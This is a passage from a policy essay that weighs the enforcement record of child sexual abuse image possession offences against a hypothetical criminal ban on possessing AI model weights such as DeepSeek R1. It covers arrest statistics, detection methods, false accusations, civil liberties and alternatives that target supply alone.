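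These totals cover every kind of child sexual abuse, including grooming and abuse in person, so they do not show what the possession offence achieves on its own. An arrest is not a finding of guilt, although by May the National Crime Agency was calling the 1,000 people "offenders". Neither statement defines safeguarding a child, which could mean taking a child away from an abuser or making sure a suspect's own children are safe while police examine his laptop.

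Court figures are more precise. Karsna and Cain (2026), in *The scale and nature of child sexual abuse*, collected them for England and Wales:

| Image offences in England and Wales | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Offences that police recorded | 42,017 | Year to March 2025 |
| Defendants prosecuted | 4,502 | 2024 |
| Defendants convicted | 3,849 | 2024 |
| Convicted of taking, making or distributing indecent photographs | 3,527 | 2024 |
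| Convicted of possessing indecent photographs | 272 | 2024 |
| Convicted of possessing prohibited images, such as drawings | 50 | 2024 |

Simple possession accounts for only 7 per cent of these convictions, mainly because English courts treat downloading an image as making one. Many of the 3,527 people convicted of the more serious-sounding offences probably only downloaded and kept files, but the figures do not separate them from people who photographed a child, so a government could not use this table to find out how its possession offence was working.

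Police charged or summonsed a suspect in 16 per cent of the image investigations they finished in the year to March 2025. They closed more than a quarter because they decided further investigation was not in the public interest. The Home Office introduced that outcome mainly to avoid giving criminal records to children who consensually share sexual pictures of themselves, so the low charging rate partly reflects a sensible policy.

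Image cases take 182 days on average from charge to completion in the Crown Court, compared with 375 for other child sexual abuse cases. Most people convicted in image cases receive a suspended or community sentence, and those who go straight to prison receive just over a year on average.

### How many offenders police have not found

The NCA estimates that up to 840,000 adults in the UK pose a sexual risk to children. It calls this 1.5 per cent of the population, but the percentage is right only for the adult population. The National Crime Agency's *CSA Scale Methodology 2023* (2023) explains how it produced an earlier version of the estimate, using a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake:

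1. Take a group whose size is known. The agency used the roughly 75,000 child sex offenders on the register in March 2020.
2. Take a second group from the same population. The agency used adults whom police caught through proactive online investigations between April 2020 and September 2022.
3. Find the share of the second group who also belong to the first. About one in ten of those caught were already on the register.
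4. Divide the size of the first group by that share. 75,000 ÷ 0.1 gives 750,000.

The agency gave a range of 680,000 to 830,000 for this figure. The range allows for chance in the sample, but not for error in the method's main assumption, that police are as likely to catch a registered offender online as an unregistered one. Registered offenders may be easier to catch because police monitor them, or harder because many have stopped offending or learned to be careful. If they were half as likely to be caught as unregistered offenders, the same data would give a total of about 410,000, and if they were twice as likely, about 1.4 million.

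The estimate also includes people who pose "varying degrees" of risk, and the agency says it cannot tell how many are offending at any given time. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the same 840,000 people as "individuals with a sexual interest in children". This is a different group, because some people with that interest never act on it.

Earlier figures cannot show a trend. The agency's estimate rose in 2021 from 300,000 to between 550,000 and 850,000, but the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Staggering' scale of online threat to children revealed* (2021) noted that the agency had changed its method. A still older figure of about 750,000 came from academic estimates of how many men have a sexual interest in children, according to Full Fact's *How many men have a sexual interest in children?*.

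At 1,000 arrests a month, police would need 70 years to arrest 840,000 people, even if nobody new began offending. The 840,000 estimate is too uncertain to treat this as a forecast, but any plausible total is far more than police can deal with by arresting people one at a time.

### What becomes of American reports

NCMEC says it linked 1.9 million of its 2025 reports to individual US states and made them available to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces and other police. The task forces carried out about 200,000 investigations and made more than 12,600 arrests in the 2024 financial year, according to the Justice Department office that funds them. Many of these cases began with undercover work or a complaint to local police, so dividing arrests by reports would not show how often a report leads to an arrest.

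Indiana's task force received 29,635 CyberTips in 2025, opened 3,164 investigations and made nearly 500 arrests, or about one arrest for every 60 tips, according to the Indianapolis radio station WIBC. Vermont's task force received 1,082 tips in 2024, completed 293 investigations, carried out 98 search warrants and brought 41 prosecutions, or about one prosecution for every 26 tips, according to VermontBiz's *AG Clark marks National Child Abuse Prevention Month*.

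Vermont's higher rate may reflect a smaller caseload, stricter sorting of reports or a different way of counting investigations. A low rate is not necessarily a failure, because several tips may concern the same person and many contain nothing police can use. But neither state's figures show how many of the tips that led nowhere concerned someone who was abusing a child.

### Too many reports to sort

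*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), by Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford, is the most detailed study of the American system. It draws on interviews with 66 people, including staff of platforms, NCMEC, police forces and charities. Estimates of the share of reports that led to an arrest in the United States ranged from about 5 to 8 per cent.

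Officers told the researchers that they were overwhelmed, but the deeper problem was that they could not tell which reports mattered most. Two reports might each contain one image and one username, yet one could lead to a person who had forwarded a picture in outrage or as a joke, and the other to a man abusing his daughter.

The study found several causes. Platforms often left out important details or did not mark an image as viral. NCMEC struggled to improve its technology quickly, partly because it could not match technology companies' salaries for engineers. The legal dispute over opening unviewed files without a warrant added delay.

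Companies can now combine reports about a viral image, and they must keep the evidence for longer. In 2025 NCMEC's analysts labelled 14.6 million files with details such as whether an image shows violence or a very young child, which helps police decide which reports to read first. But many reports still lack a location, and courts still disagree about unopened files.

British police had similar problems. The police inspectorate for England and Wales reported in 2022 that more than 25,000 devices were waiting for forensic examination. In 2023 it found that police had in some cases taken up to 18 months after learning of a suspect to make an arrest and protect children. Forces have since gained faster tools, including the scan that checks a device against the police image database.

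The number of referrals has grown in the meantime. The NCA received 93,000 from online platforms in the year to March 2026. The National Crime Agency (2026) reports that they take longer to assess than before because each tends to involve several platforms and more digital material. The agency is automating part of the work to pass urgent cases to local forces sooner.

### Reports that turn out not to be criminal

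Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged that 99,375 of them, 48 per cent, did not concern a crime under German law. Swiss federal police have put the share at around 80 per cent, a figure that opponents of scanning often quote without saying what year it comes from.

Irish figures show why such percentages vary so much. According to police data obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, NCMEC sent Ireland 4,192 referrals in 2020. Police confirmed that 852 (20 per cent) contained CSAM and classed 471 (11 per cent) as false positives, including pictures of children playing on a beach. Most of the referrals fell into neither group, so a critic could say that 80 per cent were unconfirmed and a supporter could say that 11 per cent were wrong, using the same data.

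None of these shares is the error rate of hash matching, for several reasons:

- Many reports do not come from a match with a known file. They come from users' complaints, from software that guesses whether a new picture shows abuse, or from staff who suspect grooming.
- An American company must report apparent offences under American law, while police in Germany or Ireland apply their own definitions. A picture of a teenager may be criminal in one country and lawful in another.
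- Police may class a report as useless because it lacks a location or arrived too late, even though the image shows abuse.
- Police never learn how many innocent files a company checked, so they cannot calculate a false-match rate from the reports they receive.

The German share still matters as a measure of the whole system. Nearly 100,000 times in a year, a company sent information about somebody's private communications or files to a foreign body, which passed it to the police, who found no crime. Some of those people had broken a platform's rules or sent something unpleasant, but others had done nothing wrong. The council said police in Ireland kept data on people they had already cleared.

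### What the EU lapse can show

Between 4 April and 30 July 2026, companies had no EU permission to scan private messages for CSAM. In principle, this gap could show how much scanning contributes to enforcement. If scanning matters as much as its supporters say, reports from the EU should have fallen, and new investigations and arrests should have fallen some months later.

A similar gap in 2020 and 2021 gives some idea of the likely effect on reports. Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU in December 2020, when stricter privacy rules began to cover them. NCMEC said reports about EU users fell by 58 per cent over the following 18 weeks. Nobody seems to have measured whether arrests or rescues also fell.

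Neither NCMEC nor Europol appears to have published a count of reports for the months of the lapse in 2026. The EPP Group's figure of up to 55,000 missing reports a day cannot be right as a count of CyberTips. NCMEC received about 58,000 a day worldwide in 2025, so almost all of them would have had to come from private messages in the EU.

The lapse is also a poor experiment because some large companies kept scanning. Germany may have seen a smaller change than other countries. EDRi's *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) reports that the German government had already advised providers there not to scan because they lacked a clear legal basis. EDRi opposes mass scanning, and its article gives no figures on what happened to cases.

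A useful test would compare monthly reports from each EU country before, during and after the lapse, separating private messages from public posts and companies that stopped from those that carried on. Police would have to estimate how many of the missing reports would have been good enough to investigate. A large fall in the total might have affected few cases if most of the missing reports were duplicates or not criminal, but a small fall could have done serious harm if it included the only clue to someone abusing a child.

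### What a mistake does to people

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom *The New York Times* called Mark, noticed that his young son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and he took them on his phone, which copied them to Google's servers. Google's software flagged the photographs, and two days later the company closed his account. He lost his emails, contacts and family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google supplied his phone service.

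San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, messages, location history and files. The detective concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not reach him by phone or email because Google had cut both off. Google refused to restore the account even after police had cleared him. The earlier steps had all worked as designed. His pictures were new, so a hash list could not have caught them, but Google had used software that tries to recognise unfamiliar abuse images. The reviewer who checked the result did not know about the doctor.

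Police also make errors when they trace an IP address to a home address. In 2011 police arrested Nigel Lang, a drugs counsellor in Sheffield, on suspicion of sharing abuse images. BuzzFeed News reported that another force had added an extra digit to the IP address when it requested the customer's details. Lang learned the cause only years later and received £60,000 in compensation. Sir Stanley Burnton, then the Interception of Communications Commissioner, warned in 2017 that such mistakes were far too common and that their effect on some victims had been appalling.

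Payment records can mislead too. In Operation Ore, which began in 2002, British police investigated people whose card details appeared in the records of an American company that sold access to pornographic sites, some of them showing abuse. According to widely quoted totals, police identified 7,250 suspects and made 3,744 arrests, which led to 1,451 convictions. The journalist Duncan Campbell later showed that thieves had used some of the cards and that other customers had paid for legal pornography. By one count, 33 suspects killed themselves.

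Both guilty and innocent suspects are at risk of suicide. In a systematic review, Key and colleagues (2021) concluded that people accused or convicted of child sexual abuse or image offences have a raised risk of suicide. Official British counts of apparent suicides soon after release from police custody regularly include many people arrested over alleged sexual offences. When a suspect dies, the question of guilt often remains unresolved, so nobody knows how many of these deaths followed a mistake.

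Delay makes all of this worse. While a device waits in a laboratory, the suspect may be unable to work or live with his children, and the rest of the household may be without the computers they use for school or business. Police forces do not routinely publish how long they keep the devices of people they never charge, although this is one of the harms of enforcement that would be easiest to measure.

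### Whether possession offenders also abuse children

Much of the case for pursuing people who hold images depends on how many of them also abuse children in person. *Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined the available studies and found that about 12 per cent of online offenders had an earlier contact offence in official records. In the smaller set of studies that asked the men themselves, about 55 per cent admitted one.

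Official records miss the many offences that victims never report. Self-reports may overstate offending, because most came from men in treatment or under investigation, who may not be typical. In the best-known example, Bourke and Hernandez (2009) studied 155 men in a US prison treatment programme. When the men were sentenced, the courts knew of contact offences by 26 per cent of them. By the end of treatment, 85 per cent had admitted to at least one. Critics pointed out that the men may have felt pressure to show progress by confessing.

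A Swiss study by Endrass and colleagues (2009) followed 231 men whom police had investigated for using an illegal website. About 1 per cent had an earlier conviction for abusing a child in person, and under 1 per cent were known to have committed such an offence in the following six years. Police had identified many of the men through payments, so they may have been less dangerous than men who trade images in closed forums.

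For police, the more useful number is how often an investigation that starts with images uncovers child abuse. University of New Hampshire researchers found that roughly one in six did in 2000 and 2001, counting attempted abuse. At that rate, a possession ban is a valuable way to find abusers, although most investigations find only images. The rate does not show whether the images led the men to abuse children or whether men who abuse children also tend to collect images.

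### Whether the ban reduces abuse or circulation

Courts accepted the ban on two grounds, that it shrinks the market for abuse and that it encourages people to destroy their copies, but hardly any research tests either claim. Researchers have had no good comparison group, because legislatures usually banned possession across a whole country at once and the internet changed the supply of images far more than any statute did.

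The most cited population study is weak evidence against the official argument. *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss, 2011) found that reported child sexual abuse fell after 1989, during a long period when possessing abuse images was not a crime there. The country was also leaving communism, and the study cannot separate the effect of the images from changes in policing, family life and willingness to report crime. The fall does not show that possession is harmless, and it is not evidence about harm to the children in the pictures.

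Abuse files have continued to circulate despite the ban. Wolak, Liberatore and Levine (2014) monitored one file-sharing network for a year and found almost 245,000 American computers sharing known abuse files. By comparison, US police made an estimated 4,900 arrests for possession in 2009. Fewer than 1,000 of the computers shared 100 or more of the files each, which suggests that police could remove a good deal of material by concentrating on the heaviest sharers. There might have been many more computers without the ban, but the study could not measure that.

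There is better evidence that warnings can deter people just before they access material. Prichard and colleagues (2022) set up a fake website advertising pornography of women who looked barely adult, and showed a warning to some visitors, chosen at random, before they could enter. Visitors who saw a warning were less likely to continue to the site. The advertised material was legal, and the experiment did not track whether visitors looked elsewhere, so it is stronger evidence for putting warnings on search pages than for prison sentences.

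British statistics do not show whether enforcement reduces child sexual abuse. The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated in 2019 that 7.5 per cent of adults had suffered sexual abuse as children, and in 2024 that 9.1 per cent had, but Karsna and Cain attribute the rise largely to new questions and a higher age limit. The respondents were also adults of all ages describing abuse spread over decades. Police recorded 3 per cent more child sexual abuse offences in the year to September 2025, which may reflect more abuse, more reporting or better policing. The National Crime Agency judged the threat unchanged in its *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime*, despite the record number of arrests.

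Before ministers bring the offence on CSA image-generators into force, the IWF or another approved body could count the abuse models it finds on a fixed set of sites, then repeat the count at regular intervals. Start dates are likely to differ between the parts of the UK and between EU countries. If the number of models fell first where the ban started first, that would be some of the only evidence that making possession a crime reduces the supply of a prohibited file.

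## What a ban on possessing general AI model weights would require

The UK offence on image-generators covers models made or adapted for one criminal purpose. Some legislators want to restrict general models, which people use for programming, translation, research and much else, because of what a holder might do with them.

### What legislators and campaigners have proposed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a strong model called R1. Days later U.S. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025). It would ban imports of AI technology developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after it became law. Anyone who willfully violated the ban, or willfully attempted or conspired to, would face the criminal penalties in export-control law.

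TechInformed (2025), a technology news site, reported that the bill would stop individual Americans from downloading models such as R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. It also reported fines of $100 million for companies, but in the bill's text those fines are for violating a separate ban on joint research with Chinese organisations.

The bill has no clause about keeping a model, so someone who downloaded R1 before the start date could go on using it. It also leaves "importation" undefined. If an American downloads a Chinese model from a server in Virginia, it is unclear whether the downloader or the uploader imported it. The bill's definition of AI includes any software that "uses computation as whole or part of a system to determine outcomes", which would cover a tax calculator. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*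 that the bill could damage the American technical lead it was meant to protect. The bill has not left the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's summary.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar came closer to proposing a possession offence in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department wrote safety rules.

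Accounts of the bill differ on which acts would be crimes. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, refers to developing or deploying superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds acquiring and distributing it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article opposing the bill in a libertarian magazine, reports the broadest ban, under which nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

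Prison sentences of up to 20 years would apply to certain company decision-makers and to what Tom's Guide calls "unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law". If Reason is right about possession, these individuals could include a hobbyist who kept a downloaded model knowing that it might have one of the traits. The sponsors have said that today's models already have one of them, the ability to automate research to build smarter AI.

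Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Sanders bill had little chance under a Republican majority, but Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that it was gaining support after Democrats won control in November. Casar has suggested starting with a narrower bill against AI systems that improve themselves.

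Campaigners have also drafted treaties, which mainly concern training and research. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning the development of any system that takes more than an agreed amount of computation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Barnett and Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training and dangerous research while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications".

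MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement compares it to the nuclear non-proliferation agreements. The comparison suits training better than possession. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count much as they count centrifuges. The finished weights fit on a few hard drives and can be copied without using up the original. A treaty limited to training would not remove already published models from circulation.

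### A hypothetical ban on DeepSeek R1

Suppose that officials found DeepSeek's R1 to be seriously dangerous, and the UK Parliament made it a crime to possess the model's weights from some date in 2027. Ministers do not appear to have considered such a ban, and newer open-weight models have overtaken R1. But R1 is a useful example because DeepSeek published it lawfully and allowed anyone to copy and modify it, and it spread widely before any ban.

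R1 consists of 671 billion numbers and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, so running the full model requires an expensive server. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, some of which run on an ordinary laptop. It made them by training existing open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on text that R1 generated, a process called distillation.

Parliament could ban possessing one exact file, that file and its derivatives, or any model above a certain level of capability.

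A ban on the exact file would be the easiest to understand, but it would miss most of the copies on private computers. Officials could publish the file's cryptographic hash so that any holder could check their own copy. However, people often convert a model to a less precise number format so that it fits on cheaper machines, and each conversion changes the hash.

A ban on derivatives would cover those conversions, but it is hard to say which models count as derivatives. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 in 2025 to answer political questions that the original avoided, such as those about Tiananmen Square. The result, R1 1776, is clearly a derivative. The distilled models are harder to classify, because their weights descend from Meta's and Alibaba's models and only their style of reasoning comes from R1. If learning from R1's output made a model a derivative, the ban might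 cover any later model whose training data included a lot of text written by R1, and its developer might not know that it did.

A ban defined by capability level would also cover R1's successors, which matters if the concern is what the model can do. But testers can't determine capability by inspecting the file. They have to run the model on tasks, and the result depends on the instructions and tools they give it and how long they try. Sanders and Casar include systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities. That is sensible for open weights, since anyone can fine-tune them, but it makes a holder responsible for predicting what others could turn the file into.

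Someone must also decide where to set the threshold. Under the Sanders bill, Wilkins reports, the head of the new department could define "advanced" AI and move the threshold as the technology improves. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, writes the threshold's numbers into the treaty itself. A movable threshold works for companies that hold licences and follow a regulator's announcements. Under a criminal ban on possession, however, people could become criminals for keeping a model already on their laptop because of a notice they never saw.

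For private individuals, the fairest way to define banned weights is a published list of named models and their known derivatives. The list would miss derivatives that officials had not found, but people could check whether they were breaking the law.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Investigators would need a way to recognise derivatives that are not yet on the list. Researchers have developed two kinds of test, mostly to help companies enforce their licences.

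One method of checking whether two models are related compares their weights directly. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, while fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in a statistical test that calculates how likely the observed similarity would be if the two models had been trained separately. The test correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models.

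The other test compares how models behave. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave two models the same prompts, measured how often the models chose the same next word, and compared that rate with the rate for models known to be unrelated. On collections of more than 600 models, between 90 and 95 per cent of the pairs they flagged were related, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of the related pairs. The test doesn't require access to the weights, so an investigator could apply it to a model running on someone else's server.

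Both results are impressive, but they come from research collections of models whose family relationships were already known. The largest model in the behavioural study had about four billion weights, and R1 is more than 150 times larger. Similarity also doesn't show which model descends from which, so the test may link two models that only share a parent. The two methods could also give conflicting answers about a distilled model, since its weights resemble those of Meta's model and its behaviour may resemble that of DeepSeek's.

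Even a test with a small error rate would wrongly flag many models if a site ran it on everything it hosts. Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, hosts more than two million models. Suppose that 10,000 of them descend from R1, and that a test detects 85 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 8,500 real derivatives and 19,900 unrelated models, so only 30 per cent of the flagged models would be derivatives. The same test is much more useful to an examiner who has one seized laptop and other reasons for suspicion.

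### Finding the copies

Model-sharing sites would be the easiest place to enforce the ban. Hugging Face already records a cryptographic hash for each large file, so it could remove every unchanged copy from its site within hours. Its download records might also help police identify holders, but they would often contain only an IP address. British law lets the government require internet providers to keep connection records for at most 12 months, so if the ban began in 2027, police could rarely trace someone who downloaded R1 in early 2025.

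Cloud-storage companies could compare their customers' files with the list, as many already do for abuse images. Companies that don't want to police software might refuse, and if an American law forced them to search, courts might exclude the evidence they found. Firms that rent out servers usually don't look at what customers store on them. In the EU, the temporary permission to scan private messages covers only child sexual abuse.

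People can keep model weights on their own computers without ever uploading them. To find these copies without already suspecting the owners, the government would need client-side scanning of the whole disk. Apple's abandoned design was much narrower, since it would have checked only photos being uploaded to Apple's servers. The technology would be simple, because antivirus software already compares files on a disk with lists of known code. Unlike antivirus software, which people install to protect themselves, this program would report its users to the police.

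The full version of R1 would be easier to find than the small distilled versions, because the servers that can run it are expensive and mostly belong to companies. An inspector with access to the main cloud providers could locate many of these servers. Enforcement would therefore be more effective against businesses than against someone with a distilled model on a laptop.

### Searching, proving and exempting

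Police who trace a download to a house would still have to persuade a magistrate that the file is there now. In cases involving abuse images, they can argue that collectors tend to keep the images, but someone who tried out a chatbot two years ago may well have deleted it to free up space.

If the suspect had encrypted the disk, police could serve a section 49 notice. A government that had called the model dangerous would probably treat this as a national security case, which carries the higher penalty for refusing to comply.

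Once police had the device, they could easily identify the file, but proving that the accused knew he had it would be harder than it is for images. Anyone who opens an abuse image can see what it is, but a person may use an app with a built-in language model without knowing which model it is, and some programming tools download weights automatically. In an office, dozens of employees may have access to a shared server without knowing what is on it. Prosecutors should have to prove that the accused knew he had the banned model, as Tennessee requires for CSAM software. Reversing the burden of proof, as the UK image-generator offence does, would be much harsher here because the accused would more often be innocent.

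The exemptions would have to cover far more people than those for abuse images:

- Companies that had built products on R1 would need time to replace it, or a licence to continue. Microsoft and Amazon both offered the model to their cloud customers soon after its release. A licence could require them to record where each copy is and who can use it.
- University researchers study open-weight models because they can examine the inside of them, which a company's online service does not allow. The UK's authorisation scheme for testing image models is meant for a small number of organisations and would be slow for thousands of academics.
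- People who downloaded the model lawfully would need an amnesty. Possession is a continuing act, so without one they would become offenders at midnight on the start date.

Britain's handgun amnesty took place under better conditions than an amnesty for model weights would. After Parliament banned most handguns in 1997, owners surrendered about 162,000 of them in return for compensation. The police knew who the legal owners were because each had a firearms certificate, and an owner who surrendered a gun no longer had it. Nobody keeps a register of people who have R1, and a signed statement that someone has deleted a file does not rule out a second copy on a backup drive.

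### How many holders police could reach

The *Nature* news article *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper* reported in September 2025 that R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. That count differs from the number of people who have the model, because automated systems download the same model repeatedly and many people delete it after a day.

If one person or organisation still holds a copy for every four downloads, and 4 per cent of holders are in the UK, then 10.9 million downloads imply about 109,000 UK holders (10.9 million ÷ 4 × 0.04). Neither assumption has much evidence behind it, so the table also shows the result if the first is badly wrong. The last column uses the current rate of about 12,000 arrests a year for all forms of child sexual abuse.

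| Downloads for each lasting holder | Holders in the UK | Years needed at 12,000 arrests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 22,000 | about 2 |
| 4 | about 109,000 | about 9 |
| 2 | about 218,000 | about 18 |

If, say, 100,000 people held the weights, the officers who now pursue child abusers would need more than eight years to arrest them all, and could do no other work in that time. This also assumes that police can find every holder, that nobody new downloads the model, and that nobody is arrested twice.

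A government would probably assign only part of that effort to the ban. If police moved a tenth of it, they would make 1,200 arrests a year and reach about 1 per cent of the holders. According to the National Crime Agency, police safeguard about 1,200 children for every 1,000 arrests, so they might safeguard about 1,400 fewer children each year. That estimate uses an average, and police would presumably drop their least urgent cases first, but they would still have to take officers from other work.

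The forensic laboratories would also struggle. If each of the 100,000 holders had two devices worth examining, the police would have 200,000 to check. A backlog of 25,000 devices alarmed the inspectorate in 2022.

### Where the comparison with abuse images holds and where it fails

Enforcement against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a fair guide to the practical work of enforcing a ban on model weights. Both kinds of file can be copied perfectly and cross borders easily. In both cases, a hash identifies an unchanged copy, distributors are easier to detect than holders, and police would find many holders only while investigating something else.

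The ban on child sexual abuse material is a poor guide to whether a ban on model weights would be justified. The argument in *Ferber* was that circulating the material harms the children shown in it, and R1 doesn't show anyone. If a student uses R1 to correct her English, deleting the copy on her laptop would not protect anybody.

A hash match would also be much weaker evidence than it is for CSAM, because it would show only that someone had a general tool, as finding a chemistry set would. Without victims or witnesses, police would receive few complaints and would rely almost entirely on scanning for evidence.

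The most important difference between abuse images and model weights is how harm relates to the number of holders. When police remove half the copies of an abuse image, they reduce the harm by something like half. If the danger is that one person will use a model to help cause mass deaths, the number of copies matters much less than who has them.

Suppose that ten of the 100,000 British holders would misuse the model, and that an amnesty persuades 90 per cent of the harmless holders to delete it but only one of the ten dangerous ones. The number of holders would fall by about 90 per cent, but the danger would fall by only 10 per cent. If ministers reported that nine out of ten people had complied, the figure would be accurate but would overstate how much the amnesty had reduced the danger.

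The same example provides the best practical argument for a ban. Before the ban, one holder in 10,000 is dangerous. Afterwards, about one in 1,100 is, so police who come across a copy have more reason to investigate further. But more than 99.9 per cent of those who kept the file would still be merely stubborn, careless or unaware of the law.

### What it would cost in civil liberties

Scanning private storage would do the most harm. A ban that relied on supply records and chance discoveries would miss most holders. To find more of them, the government would have to scan the computers of people it had no reason to suspect, including journalists, lawyers and doctors. Governments could later scan for other files too. Critics raised this objection to Apple's plan to scan for child sexual abuse images, but Apple was at least looking for material that almost nobody may lawfully have.

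A ban on model weights would have less need for secret hash lists than the ban on CSAM does, because publishing the hash of a named model helps nobody to misuse it. Officials might be tempted to keep a list secret if they banned models by capability, because they might not want to reveal which tests a model had failed or how they recognise a derivative. A holder could then be guilty of possessing a file that he had no way of knowing was illegal, so any list used for prosecutions should be public.

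With 100,000 offenders and a few hundred prosecutions, police and prosecutors would choose whom to charge. They could easily use the possession offence against people they disliked for other reasons. Officers have used a counter-terrorism power to stop a French publisher over a public order matter. Requiring the Director of Public Prosecutions' consent would help, but a wide law would then depend heavily on prosecutors' restraint, as the British terrorism and image offences do.

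A ban would harm independent research in ways that are hard to measure. Outsiders who have a model's weights can check its developer's claims about safety or political bias without the developer's permission. If they needed a government licence to hold them, the officials who had declared a model dangerous would decide who could test that finding.

A ban would also give companies more control over AI, because people who could not run a model themselves would have to use a company's service, which can record what they ask and refuse to answer. Perplexity made R1 1776 by removing the political restrictions from DeepSeek's model, which it could do only because it had the weights. A ban on derivatives would make this improved version as illegal as the original.

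In the United States, some of these objections might succeed in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument for protecting weights is weaker because people don't read them, but a court might still protect a researcher who publishes them so that others can study the model. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

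### Whether severe risks could justify the ban

Supporters of a ban can accept all of these drawbacks and still argue that the danger may be much greater. Governments already restrict who may keep anthrax or smallpox, and few people regard those laws as oppressive. If a model could give an ordinary person the knowledge and planning ability of a skilled weapons laboratory, a government that left it on 100,000 laptops would be taking an extraordinary risk. It could not wait for proof of the danger, because that proof might be an attack that killed millions. The *Stanley* footnote leaves room for this argument.

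The reply is right that a sufficiently dangerous file could justify severe measures, but it is less convincing about possession bans, which do little to reduce this kind of danger once a model is public. Suppose a model creates a one in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use it to kill a million people, an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year. Cutting that risk by 10 per cent would save an average of 100 lives a year, but a ban by the UK alone would reach only about 4 per cent of the world's holders and save an average of four. These numbers are invented, but a higher chance of disaster would raise both savings in proportion, so acting alone would still save far fewer lives than acting with other countries.

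A possession offence would still have some value alongside other evidence. If detectives found the model on the computer of someone who was also buying laboratory equipment and praising past attacks, they could arrest him before he went further. In the UK, section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000 probably allows such an arrest already, because a weights file could count as an article held in suspicious circumstances.

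To justify a general possession ban, a government would therefore need evidence that the model adds to what attackers can already do, that other countries will also act, and that narrower offences would not be enough. A government might have such evidence for some future model. It should have to present that evidence to an independent body before criminalising possession by people who downloaded the file lawfully, and the ban should expire unless legislators renew it.

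### Banning supply alone

Legislators could instead punish only those who publish, host or sell a dangerous model. Most recent American proposals are closer to this approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Another bill, S. 2938 (text on Congress.wiki), would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced systems and advise Congress on their dangers.

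| | Ban on possession | Ban on supply alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Everyone with a copy, perhaps 100,000 people in the UK | Developers, model-sharing sites and cloud companies |
| Where enforcement happens | Homes, offices and private storage | Mostly public websites and company premises |
| Effect before release | Adds little | Can keep the model from spreading at all |
| Effect after release | Reaches existing copies, if police can find them | Leaves existing copies in place but makes new ones harder to get |
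| Main legal burden on the public | Must know what is on their devices | Must find another source or use a different model |

A ban on supply works best before release, when the state has to deal with only one developer, which has an address, lawyers and something to lose, and officials can test the model before anyone else has it. But the ban is hard to enforce against developers abroad. DeepSeek is in China, so a UK order would not have stopped it publishing R1.

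A supply ban is less complete after a model's release, but still useful. British police could tell Hugging Face which files are banned, and Parliament could protect it from liability if it removed them promptly, as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does for hosts of CSA image-generators. People could still find R1 on foreign sites, but that would take some effort, and most casual users would move to another model.

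Banning distribution but not possession would resemble the law on obscene films after *Stanley*, when Georgia could prosecute people for selling the films but not for keeping them at home. This is a better starting point for general model weights than a possession offence, particularly if prosecutors can also charge a holder who intends to cause serious harm. It would not stop someone who already has the model, tells nobody his plans and does nothing else suspicious. A possession ban would probably not stop him either, unless police searched his computer for another reason.
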